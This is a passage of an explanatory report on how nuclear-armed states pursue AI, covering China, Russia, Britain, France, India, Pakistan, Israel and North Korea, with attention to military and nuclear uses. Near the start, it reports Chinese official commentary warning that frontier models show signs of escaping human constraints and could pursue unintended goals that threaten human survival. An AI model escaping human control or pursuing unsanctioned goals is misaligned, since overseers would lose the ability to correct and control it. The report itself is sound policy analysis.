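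At home, the five-year plan includes risk management throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only harms it names in that passage are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. In March 2026, the NDRC called for progress on AI legislation, while the legislature's standing committee promised only more research. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* noted that the committee's wording did not suggest a comprehensive AI law was close. Lawmakers were more likely to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they did with the Cybersecurity Law in 2025.

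Chinese officials are now also concerned about AI that people cannot control. Thorbecke's opinion column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) highlighted a warning in Beijing's AI safety framework that AI development may become self-accelerating. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worry researchers at the American developer Anthropic.

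The bluntest warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". Qing Yuan also wrote that intelligent military command systems shorten the time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgement could easily escalate a conflict.

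According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. In the same post, jacquesthibs cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Party journals do not publish warnings of this kind carelessly, so the essay is good evidence that the subject has become respectable in Beijing, though much weaker evidence that the government would accept limits on its own developers.

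In an essay in *Qiushi*'s web edition on 27 November, Qing Yuan proposed safety red lines, room for industry to experiment, and AI that always remains under human control, but not slowing down. Qing Yuan blamed export controls and exclusive groups of states for a loss of trust that has stalled cooperation on military AI, and recommended rebuilding that trust through less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, while leaving autonomous weapons to long-term dialogue. If Beijing follows that order, talks about AI in nuclear command could be a long way off.

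## Russia, Britain and France: independence and military use

Russia, Britain and France own about half of the world's nuclear warheads, but none of them is close to the United States or China in AI. All three governments still talk about leadership in AI, but their plans and contracts are mostly meant to put it to use, especially in the armed forces, and to make sure that no foreign government can cut off their access to it.

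### Russia's ambitions and its computers

At the start of the school year in September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. Writers still quote the remark as evidence of a Russian bid for primacy, but they usually omit that he also said nobody should gain a monopoly and that, if Russia came to lead, it would share its knowledge with other countries as it did with nuclear technology. He announced no programme or budget with the remark.

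A national strategy followed two years later, in a decree of the President of the Russian Federation (2019). Putin ordered the government to fund it in the federal budgets for 2020 to 2030 and to report to him on progress every year. The decree is a firmer commitment than a speech, but the strategy is less ambitious, stating only that Russia could become one of the international leaders in AI.

Putin revised the strategy in February 2024. CGTN (2024), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Russia was then facing its worst labour shortage in decades, with the biggest brain drain in software development. The new targets for 2030 mostly concern capacity and use. Universities are to produce at least 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from about 3,000 in 2022, and 80 per cent of workers are to have some skill in using AI, up from 5 per cent. Putin has also cited a goal for AI to add a total of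 more than 11 trillion roubles to GDP by 2030, according to TASS's *Putin orders creation of national plan for implementation of generative AI* (2025).

Russia's target for computing power shows how far it is from the frontier. The combined capacity of its supercomputers is to grow from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second. President Biden's 2023 order required American developers to notify their government of training runs of 10²⁶ calculations. At 1 exaflop, a run of that size would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, even if Russia used all its supercomputers continuously for a single AI model, which no government would do. The run might take months if the target is measured in the precise arithmetic usually used to rank supercomputers, because chips do the less precise arithmetic used in AI at least ten times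 faster.

The United States and its allies have restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia since 2022, making it difficult for the country to buy more. This leaves it with smuggled, stockpiled or Chinese hardware. Russian developers also use Chinese software. Yandex, the country's largest internet company, trained YandexGPT 5 Pro starting from the published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Qwen, a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba.

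In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI. Its members, listed in Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026), include the head of the domestic security service, the finance minister and the chief executive of Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that builds some of Russia's main models. The commission coordinates AI work across the state and is supposed to analyse and "neutralize" threats from AI. Its membership suggests that the Kremlin sees AI as a matter of security as much as growth. At a Kremlin meeting in April, Putin linked AI to competitiveness and technological independence, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026).

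At Sberbank's annual AI conference on 26 November 2026, he proposed updating the national strategy to run until 2036. *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted him as saying that Russia should be at the forefront of AI. But he said that having the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority. He added that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive, that their long-run commercial success is uncertain, and that banks lending to such projects are taking a risk.

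The second argument is convenient for Putin, because Russia cannot afford the most advanced models. It is also very different from his 2017 remark. He seemed more worried about a situation in which someone abroad "presses a button" and everything stops working. He wants Russia to set its own requirements for the safety and behaviour of its models, partly because he thinks models trained on foreign values pass those values on to millions of users.

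### The war in Ukraine and Russian military AI

Russia's army has needed AI for a more immediate purpose. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio, using video from its camera, and both sides in Ukraine jam those signals heavily, often in the last few hundred metres before the target. A drone with a small computer on board can compare what its camera sees with stored images, find its way without satellite navigation and keep following a target after the link has failed. (A thin fibre-optic cable unreeling behind the drone solves the same problem without any AI, but limits its range.)

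In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a captured Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets by itself. Its computer was a Jetson Orin module from the American chipmaker Nvidia, mounted on a Chinese board. Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia evades sanctions, but the captured components could be examined. Russia's shortage of large computers matters little for this work, because a module that fits in a drone costs hundreds of dollars and thousands of flights over the front supply training data. In 2025 Russia made its uncrewed systems forces a separate branch of the military.

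Russia is adopting AI under pressure, and so far we can infer little from this about its nuclear forces. Its best-known examples of nuclear automation, the Perimeter backup command network and the Poseidon nuclear torpedo, both predate its AI strategy. In a November speech, Putin warned that AI could become an even more powerful weapon in human hands, but he opposed "excessive prohibitions". Russian diplomats have similarly resisted the phrase "meaningful human control" in talks about autonomous weapons.

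### Britain: selective leadership, American suppliers

Britain's main AI policy document is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government. According to the OECD, the plan aims to secure Britain's place as a "world-leading AI nation", and ministers committed to all 50 of Clifford's recommendations. The plan covers computing power and data, the spread of AI through the economy and public services, and support for British AI companies.

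A year later, ministers described the goal more cautiously. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* quoted Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, saying that Britain "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on data centres. This caution reflects the government's limited funding. Its progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that invests in British firms. That could help a company with a good idea, but it would not pay for a frontier laboratory.

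The UK government reports that the country's AI computing capacity grew from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025, and it aims for 420 by 2030. These figures overstate Britain's lead over Russia, which has one exaflop, because Britain counts faster, less precise calculations. By June 2026, the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026) reported a "growing focus on strategic and sovereign capabilities", although private investors, many of them American, will own much of the new capacity.

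Britain's Ministry of Defence had set its own goals earlier, in its Defence AI Strategy of June 2022. It wanted to be the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation in AI "for our size". That qualifier makes the aim different from American dominance, since a small force can achieve it even if another country is ahead. The ministry planned to make its staff and data ready for AI, then to adopt the technology "at pace and scale" in everything from office work to weapons.

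Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" in 2027, a network to connect sensors, the people who choose targets and whichever weapon is best placed to hit them. For example, a drone might find a target and a ship or an aircraft might attack it minutes later. Ministers promised more than £1 billion for the project. In September 2025 the defence ministry also announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, to develop AI for planning and targeting.

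Britain already relies on the United States for its Trident missiles, which come from a stock shared with the US Navy, but it builds its own warheads and submarines, and only the prime minister can authorise the weapons' use. British governments have long held that a deterrent can be operationally independent even if much of the hardware comes from an ally. They seem to be applying the same reasoning to AI. In the 2022 strategy, Britain set one explicit limit, promising to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons however it uses AI in its strategic systems. It repeated this commitment that year in a joint paper with France and the United States.

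### France: choosing which dependencies to accept

French governments have rejected that reasoning about nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and they are trying to avoid it in AI. The third phase of the national AI strategy began in February 2025 around an international summit in Paris, where President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, much of it to come from investors in the United Arab Emirates, Canada and the United States. Locating data centres in France and running them on French nuclear electricity gives the government some control over them, but less than ownership would. In July 2025 the government added targets for all large companies, 80 per cent of small and medium-sized ones and half of the very smallest to use AI by 2030.

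France's defence AI effort is more strictly national. In May 2024 the armed forces ministry created a defence AI agency, AMIAD. It answers directly to the minister and is supposed to turn experiments into equipment that forces can use, according to *Innovation AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense*, an article on the website of AASSDN, a French intelligence veterans' association. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that one AMIAD project, Pendragon, aims to create a combat unit of autonomous robots, and that France prefers language models from the Paris company Mistral AI to foreign ones.

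The ministry has since acted on that preference, notifying Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025 (Army Recognition, *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision-making*). The software will run on French infrastructure. The agreement also covers public bodies attached to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). The commission designs French nuclear warheads but also does a great deal of civilian research, so its access to Mistral's models does not show that anyone uses them on weapons.

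In June 2026 France's armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest", which she said put it on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. The status is mainly a legal one. European law lets a government bypass normal purchasing procedures for such interests, as the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) explains, and Vautrin expects some purchases to take weeks instead of months. The ministry defines defence AI as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force. It wants to control "the dependencies to which it consents", which implies that it will accept some.

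Parliament's lower house had moved in the same direction in April, when deputies adopted *Amendement N°450* (Pouzyreff and Vignon, 2026) for a report attached to the military planning bill. The amendment proposed that AI should spread across all components of the forces, from data collection to decision support. It makes no exception for nuclear forces, but it doesn't order anything specific for them.

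### Macron's deterrence speech

On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany, Macron announced the largest change in French nuclear policy for decades. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* describes the planned increase in warheads as the first since 1992. Under what Macron calls "forward deterrence", allies will be able to take part in French nuclear exercises, and French nuclear-capable aircraft may at times deploy to their territory.

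*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026) does not mention AI. The closest it comes is a remark that civil nuclear power could meet the very large energy needs of new technologies. Macron's reasons for adding warheads were improving enemy defences, the rise of regional powers, possible coordination between adversaries, and proliferation. AI could strengthen enemy defences further, for instance by helping a missile shield tell warheads from decoys, but Macron did not make that argument.

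The Ministère des Armées brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française* does not mention AI either. It describes command centres hardened against attack, national communications links with backups, and a president who alone can order a nuclear strike. It also describes how France has guaranteed its warheads without test explosions since 1996, using physical models, experiments and simulations on powerful computers. Such computers are also useful for AI, and French weapons scientists may well use machine learning in this work, but the brochure does not say so.

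The omission has at least two possible explanations. French officials may see no important role for AI in nuclear operations, or they may prefer to keep any role secret and to present deterrence as the will of one elected person. The speech is consistent with both. It is clearer that France decided to enlarge its arsenal without citing a rival's AI, so this expansion is poor evidence that AI competition is already driving nuclear build-ups.

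### Three answers to the same problem

| State | Does it seek to lead? | Does it seek independence? | Does it seek to adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Putin says so, but the computing target falls far short | Yes, above all; sanctions leave little choice, and Chinese and smuggled technology fills gaps | Yes, through a national plan and, fastest of all, in drones |
| Britain | In selected fields | Increasingly, while relying on American missiles and software | Yes, above all, with a targeting network due in 2027 |
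| France | In Europe and in some technologies | Yes, above all in defence | Yes, with targets for companies and an agency for the armed forces |

Independence means something different for Russia than for Britain and France, because the United States is Russia's main nuclear adversary and the other two countries' ally. Russian planners never expected to run their forces on American models, but they have to worry about how those models might improve American targeting, missile defence and cyberattack. Russia's dependence on China is another problem. Macron called it "extreme", though he was speaking of the relationship in general. British and French planners worry about losing access to a supplier they would prefer to keep.

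The three arsenals also differ in how vulnerable they are to detection. Russia's is spread over land, sea and air, so no single discovery would expose all of it, though its silos still give it a reason to launch early. Britain has no backup if an enemy finds its submarine on patrol. France also keeps at least one submarine at sea and can arm aircraft with nuclear cruise missiles, but its bases are few and well known.

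Britain and France need their submarines to stay hidden and in contact far more than they need faster decisions. A sensor network that made submarines easier to find would hurt Britain more than Russia, even if an ally built it first, because the methods would spread. Russia would benefit more than Britain or France from software that sorted warnings quickly, but errors in that software would also put Russia at greater risk.

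### Can they manage without frontier AI?

On an optimistic view, countries in this position can let others pay for the AI race. *The race worth winning*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that middle powers (states with capable institutions but no frontier AI of their own) do not need to win a race they would have lost anyway. The argument is stronger for nuclear-armed states. Macron said in March that France does not need an arsenal as large as its enemies', only the certainty of causing damage from which they could not recover. Nuclear-armed states may likewise not need AI as capable as their enemies'.

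In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sam Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil sort possible futures by how fast frontier AI advances and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. The combinations give four worlds: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

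When the gap between open models and the best closed ones is small, the optimists are mostly right. Britain and France could run an open model on their own machines, and no foreign government could withdraw the copy they already had. The advantage would go to whoever used the model well. Russia could likewise keep using the Chinese models it already had, even if Beijing stopped publishing new ones. Slow ministries would still fall behind if progress were fast, but money and organisation could fix that.

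Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. American companies stop rivals from copying their models, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and security agencies restrict who may use systems with strong cyber and military abilities. The US government has already begun to impose such restrictions. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its models Mythos and Fable, less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. It also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, but later lifted both restrictions.

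Britain and France kept their ability to retaliate after the cut-off, because their warheads, submarines and launch procedures do not depend on commercial American AI models. An ally could, however, lose access to the best available tool for finding flaws in its own software at a time when an adversary might have something comparable. Nuclear command networks are largely separate from the internet, but shipyards, suppliers and maintenance systems are less isolated, and a weakness in them could affect a submarine before it sailed.

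The French principle of sufficiency applies only partly to AI. A planner can estimate how many warheads must get through a known missile defence, and add some if the defence improves. It is much harder to estimate how much AI is enough to protect a network from an attacker whose methods nobody has seen. In Chokepoint World, the deterrent would probably still prevent invasion or nuclear attack, but the country could lose much of its position through economic pressure, espionage and sabotage that no prime minister or president would answer with nuclear weapons.

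Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend holding something that the leaders need, such as a critical part of the AI supply chain, because this helps in almost every scenario and most in the dangerous ones. Another option is close alignment with a superpower. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) notes that this brings the best technology quickly but leaves the junior partner with little room to manoeuvre if the senior one changes its priorities. This fairly describes Britain's approach. Russia has few allies to pool resources with, and depending more on China would defeat the purpose of its policy.

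Others want middle powers to build frontier models together. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies, according to Reed. Britain's £500 million for sovereign AI is well under 1 per cent of that. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Under a 2010 treaty, Britain and France already share the radiography machines and detectors that each needs to check its warheads, while each runs its own experiments and keeps its weapons under national control. They could share computing power on similar terms, though the computers would cost far more and be obsolete within a few years.

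## India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea: development, rivalry and secrecy

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have a combined stockpile of about 510 warheads, roughly 5 per cent of the stockpiles of all nine nuclear-armed states. None of the four has announced a plan to lead the world in AI. India and Pakistan want AI chiefly for economic development, though both also worry about relying on foreign suppliers. Israel wants to keep its technological edge, and Kim Jong Un's recent statements on AI mostly concern weapons. The four differ even more in how much public information is available than in their aims. India publishes the hourly rental price of its AI chips, while much of the evidence on North Korea comes from state media and from foreign companies that North Koreans have deceived.

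### India: AI for development, on rented chips

In June 2018 the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, set out the country's approach in its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, under the slogan "#AIforAll". NITI Aayog wanted India to be "among leaders" in AI but admitted that the country was some way from regularly producing pioneering technology. It proposed to exploit the "late-movers' advantage" by adapting other countries' inventions to India's needs, then offering the results to developing countries with similar problems. The priority fields were health care, agriculture, education, cities and transport, where NITI Aayog thought private companies would invest too little without the state. The paper deliberately left out costs and methods of execution, so it committed the government to very little.

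In March 2024, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion) over five years. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* gave the same total in October 2026. Much of the money subsidises computing. Private companies install the chips and the government pays part of the rent, so a start-up or university can use one for 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour. The original target was 10,000 chips. By February 2026 the scheme had more than 38,000, according to the government's Press Information Bureau, and Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reported that officials were adding another 20,000.

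On paper, this is a lot of computing power. If all 38,000 chips were Nvidia H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and running at 40 per cent of full speed, together they would do about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about eleven weeks.

In practice nobody could use the Indian chips this way, because they come from several makers, sit in data centres in six cities and serve many small customers. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, says the government had approved 237 subsidised projects with 9.3 million chip-hours by August 2026. The whole pool could supply that in only about ten days, though the total may leave out larger allocations to companies that build models. The government had also ordered a 1.1-exaflop AI system. If that figure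 is for the fast arithmetic used in AI, the system is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s, which is useful for research but far too small for a frontier model.

India has paid more attention to independence in AI since 2018. The government is supporting 20 proposals for Indian-made models, 12 of them large systems that handle images or sound as well as text. Some of the first models, from companies such as Sarvam AI, specialise in Indian languages. Construction World reports that in some cases they beat frontier models on regional tests, especially at understanding documents. A ministry could use such a model without sending its files abroad.

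The chips are harder to replace. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* acknowledges that one country makes most of them but does not name it. That country is Taiwan, which works largely from American designs. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a second semiconductor programme worth 1.27 trillion rupees, about twelve times the budget of the AI mission. Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026) reported that the official reasons included national security and technological leadership in critical industries. Factories for advanced chips take many years to build, so India will rent or buy foreign chips well into the 2030s.

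India presented its approach to AI at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, under the theme "Welfare for All, Happiness of All". The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, had concentrated on the dangers of frontier AI, but Indian officials talked more about access. The Press Information Bureau's account of the summit contrasted India, where chips are shared and cheap to use, with countries where a few corporations control the infrastructure.

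After a task force reported in 2018, India's defence ministry created a Defence AI Council under the defence minister and a project agency with a budget of 1 billion rupees (about $11 million) a year. In 2022 the ministry exhibited 75 AI products for defence, many of them for surveillance, logistics and maintenance. In 2025, after the May conflict with Pakistan, Indian newspapers reported that the army planned to expand its use of AI across intelligence analysis and decision support by 2027.

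In October 2024 India approved 52 surveillance satellites at a cost of about 270 billion rupees, more than twice the budget of its AI mission. Software that sorts the satellites' images could matter more to Pakistan's missile crews than any Indian language model.

India's main aim is AI adoption, though independence is becoming more important. The evidence on civilian AI is firm because the government publishes budgets, prices and numbers of chips. The evidence on the armed forces is patchier, since an exhibition of 75 products does not show how many of them military units use. It is not publicly known whether India has put any AI into its nuclear command system.

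### Pakistan: large targets and an eye on India

Pakistan's cabinet approved the country's first National AI Policy at the end of July 2025. Arab News' *Pakistan approves AI Policy 2025 to create jobs for youth* (2025) reported that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif expected AI to improve productivity in agriculture, public services and governance. India's planners had the same benefits in mind seven years earlier.

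The targets of Pakistan's national AI policy are hard to establish because press reports disagree. The Express Tribune (2025) listed 1 million trained professionals by 2030, 1,000 local AI products and 50,000 civic projects. Arab News' *Pakistan unveils national AI policy to boost innovation, jobs and ethical governance* (2025), which drew on the policy text, gave the training deadline as 2027. Nukta's *Pakistan unveils national AI policy* gave the number of civic projects as "more than 50", and added 3.5 million AI-linked jobs, 3,000 scholarships a year and 50 sector-specific models.

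The thousandfold gap between 50 and 50,000 projects is probably an error. Even an agreed figure would mean little without a definition, since a "trained professional" could be someone with a degree or someone who has taken a short online course. Pakistan is also under an International Monetary Fund lending programme and has much less to spend than India. The targets strongly suggest that the government wants AI across the economy, but they give little reason to expect that it will succeed.

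Independence is the other main theme. MEA Tech Watch's *Pakistan advances sovereign AI strategy to boost digital autonomy by 2030* (2026) describes a plan to reduce technological dependence and strengthen national control over data, algorithms and digital infrastructure. Pakistan could partly achieve this by running open models on its own computers. Independence is harder for its armed forces, because China supplied about four-fifths of the country's arms imports in 2020–24, and future Chinese aircraft, air defences and drones will probably come with AI built in. Relying on China is a risk for civilian AI too. According to i24NEWS's *Military use, cyberattacks and political messaging* (2026), Beijing has been debating whether to make its most advanced models unavailable outside China.

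Pakistani officials usually discuss military AI in connection with India. Pakistan's air force opened a centre for AI and computing in 2020. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Defence Minister Khawaja Asif described that May's fighting with India as the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and high-speed cruise missiles able to carry nuclear warheads against another. He offered it as an example of how AI makes war more dangerous.

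Asif had an obvious interest in blaming India, and "autonomous" can describe anything from a drone that follows a programmed route to one that chooses its own target, so his speech is better evidence of Pakistan's fears than of India's weapons capabilities.

Pakistan's worry about its arsenal has a basis in geography. The country relies mainly on land-based missiles and is narrow enough for Indian satellites to cover often. India buys many of its sensors and missiles with China in mind, but the same satellites pass over Pakistan. An Indian planner may regard a new system as a modest response to China while a Pakistani planner sees it as a threat to the whole arsenal. Indian subsidies for farming software and speech recognition have little to do with this threat, and Islamabad would be wrong to read them as military preparation.

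Pakistan, too, has a stated national aim of combining AI adoption with independence, and its unstated military aim is to avoid falling behind India. It is unclear whether Pakistan will carry out its published policy. Most of the evidence on the armed forces comes from speeches and the names of new centres.

### Israel: a public AI programme and an unacknowledged arsenal

Israel has strong universities and a large technology industry, but with about ten million people it is too small to compete with the United States or China in every area of AI. i24NEWS describes its approach as light regulation and heavy investment to secure a place in the global AI race. The government began the second phase of its national AI programme in September 2024, with about 500 million shekels (then roughly $130 million) to spend by 2027 on research, skilled people and computing. In early 2025 it chose the cloud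 company Nebius to build a national supercomputer.

In 2025 the government also set up a national AI directorate in the prime minister's office and put Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general, in charge. In January 2026 Askal signed a joint statement with the United States on AI cooperation. Israel wants its own technology, but it seeks security through a close partnership with the United States, the leader in AI, whereas France seeks it by reducing its dependence on the United States.

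Israel's armed forces adopted AI early and have used it heavily. In January 2025 the defence ministry created an administration for AI and autonomy to speed up work on uncrewed systems and battlefield software. The military's best-known use of AI is choosing targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts verified each target independently.

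No comparable testimony exists about Israel's nuclear forces, and none is likely, because Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Israeli leaders have said for decades that their country will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. A government that does not acknowledge the weapons cannot publish a doctrine stating what software may do in a nuclear crisis, and its commanders cannot answer legislators' questions about AI and nuclear decisions the way General Cotton did in the US Senate.

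Secrecy laws block most other ways of getting information. Military censors review Israeli reporting on security, and journalists who mention the nuclear arsenal usually attribute its existence to foreign reports. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described the Dimona nuclear site to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Israel has also stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors do not visit Dimona under the treaty.

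Outsiders can study only the equipment around Israel's nuclear arsenal, such as missile-defence radars, submarines and reconnaissance satellites. The missile defences already rely heavily on automation because they have to classify incoming missiles within minutes. But a researcher who learned that a radar used machine learning would still not know whether its data went to anyone with authority over nuclear weapons. Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons also prevents it from promising to keep them under human control, so the lack of such a promise is not evidence that it has automated that control.

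Regional advantage best describes Israel's aim, although officials more often talk about remaining among the world's leading AI countries. Israel's civilian programme and its use of AI in conventional war are reasonably well documented. There is no direct public evidence about AI in its nuclear forces.

### North Korea: drones first, with most of the evidence from outside

North Korea has published no national AI strategy comparable to the others, so Kim Jong Un's speeches have to substitute for one. When he watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones in March 2025, he said that unmanned equipment and AI should be "top-prioritized" in modernising the armed forces, according to *Kim Jong Un oversees tests of AI suicide drones* (Sobhan, 2025). *North Korea's Kim oversees drone test, orders AI development* (The Standard) reports that he gave similar instructions in September.

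The ruling party turned this into a five-year commitment at its Ninth Congress in February 2026. TASS's *North Korean leader announces development of new secret weapons, anti-satellite technology* lists AI-powered unmanned attack systems among the planned weapons, alongside intercontinental missiles, reconnaissance satellites and anti-satellite weapons. Kim promised a level of defence that adversaries "cannot reach". In the same speech, he said North Korea would increase its number of nuclear weapons (Malay Mail, 2026), but the published accounts do not say that AI would control them.

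By October 2026, Kim was calling for "absolute superiority" in drone technology, speaking at what South Korea's unification ministry called the North's first exhibition devoted entirely to drones. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) reported that the mock targets resembled South Korean howitzers and American tanks. This suggests that he wants an advantage over the forces across the border rather than world leadership. He also has a practical reason, since the North Koreans sent to support Russia's war against Ukraine, more than 16,000 by South Korean intelligence's estimate, have seen what cheap drones can do.

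Foreign observers cannot check most of North Korea's claims about AI in its drones. ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026) carried an Associated Press warning that no independent journalists had attended the event and that nobody could verify the official photographs. A photograph of a drone hitting a truck also cannot show whether software found the truck or a pilot steered the drone by radio.

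The evidence on North Korean computer crime is much better, because foreign companies can examine what was done to them. *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), published by 38 North, a specialist website run by the Stimson Center in Washington, describes how North Koreans use language models to get remote jobs under false identities. One applicant copied the subtitles of a video interview into a model and read out its replies. About 20 other companies contacted him the same day, all offering work in AI development. Since late 2025, more of these workers have used faked faces and altered voices. Their wages support weapons programmes and domestic projects, and some steal their employers' technology.

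Scientific papers show some of North Korea's domestic AI research. 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) traces an AI research institute to 2013 and describes a 2022 North Korean study of wargaming. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They rewarded the program for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy and for how long it survived. The study modelled a local artillery battle, which is very different from nuclear strategy. Another team used an algorithm to arrange fuel in a power reactor. 38 North considers that work civilian but recommends watching the researchers, because their knowledge of how fuel changes inside a reactor is also relevant to plutonium.

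UN sanctions have slowed this research without isolating it. A 2016 Security Council resolution prohibits most scientific cooperation with North Korea, yet 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) found continuing links in papers co-written with foreigners. Researchers can also download a trained model and retrain it on a small set of their own images, which takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch. This might turn a civilian program that recognises objects from the air into one that recognises tanks. Russia offers another route, since the treaty Putin and Kim signed in June 2024 covers AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*.

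Only a few claims connect AI with nuclear forces. In February 2026, after receiving 50 new 600 mm rocket launchers, Kim said that the launcher used AI and a "compound targeting system", according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026* (2026). The launcher fires short-range ballistic missiles, and North Korea has said since 2022 that it can carry tactical nuclear warheads. The institute thinks such missiles could help the North get through South Korea's missile defences and so strengthen its nuclear deterrent. But Kim did not explain what the AI does, and the term could cover an ordinary fire-control computer.

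Daily NK's *From drones to nukes North Korea pushes AI military modernization plan* reports that the General Staff ordered every service, including the Strategic Force, which operates nuclear missiles, to plan AI-based combat systems ahead of the congress. Daily NK relied on an unnamed source inside the country, and the order as described concerned remote control of crewed and uncrewed systems, not launch decisions. 38 North predicts that North Korea will experiment with "AI-based command structures for strategic forces". That prospect is more worrying because the country's 2022 nuclear law provides for automatic retaliation if an enemy attacks the leadership, but the law is not evidence that any AI is in place.

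North Korea wants a military advantage over South Korea and as much independence as sanctions allow. Kim has repeated this aim for two years and put it into a five-year plan, so there is little doubt about it. The country's criminal use of AI is well established, but the performance of its drones is uncertain, and claims about AI in its nuclear command are close to guesswork. Even without frontier models, a poor state can cause trouble. Su and colleagues warn that AI in non-nuclear weapons can give technologically limited states new ways to disrupt an adversary's forces. A swarm of cheap drones near an airfield or a radar would be an example.

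### The nine states compared

Most states have several aims, and the table below gives the one or two most prominent in their documents and spending. These are the governments' stated aims, except where noted.

| State | Main stated aim | Key document and date | Military emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Primacy, with rapid adoption | America's AI Action Plan, July 2025; military AI strategy, January 2026 | Putting the newest commercial models into use quickly, from battle management to office work |
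| China | World leadership by 2030 and adoption throughout the economy | New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017; AI Plus, August 2025 | "Intelligentized" warfare, especially uncrewed forces and support for commanders |
| Russia | Independence, alongside talk of leadership | National AI strategy, 2019, revised February 2024 | Drones that keep working when the enemy jams their signals |
| United Kingdom | Adoption, with leadership in selected fields | Defence AI Strategy, June 2022; AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | A network linking sensors, commanders and weapons |
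| France | Independence, with adoption by companies and the state | Third phase of the national AI strategy, February 2025 | French software on French infrastructure; combat robots |
| India | Adoption for development, with growing attention to independence | National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, June 2018; IndiaAI Mission, March 2024 | Surveillance, intelligence analysis and logistics |
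| Pakistan | Adoption and independence | National AI Policy, July 2025 | Keeping up with India (inferred from officials' statements) |
| Israel | A place among the leading AI countries; in practice, regional advantage | Second phase of the national AI programme, September 2024 | Intelligence, targeting and uncrewed systems; nothing stated on nuclear forces |
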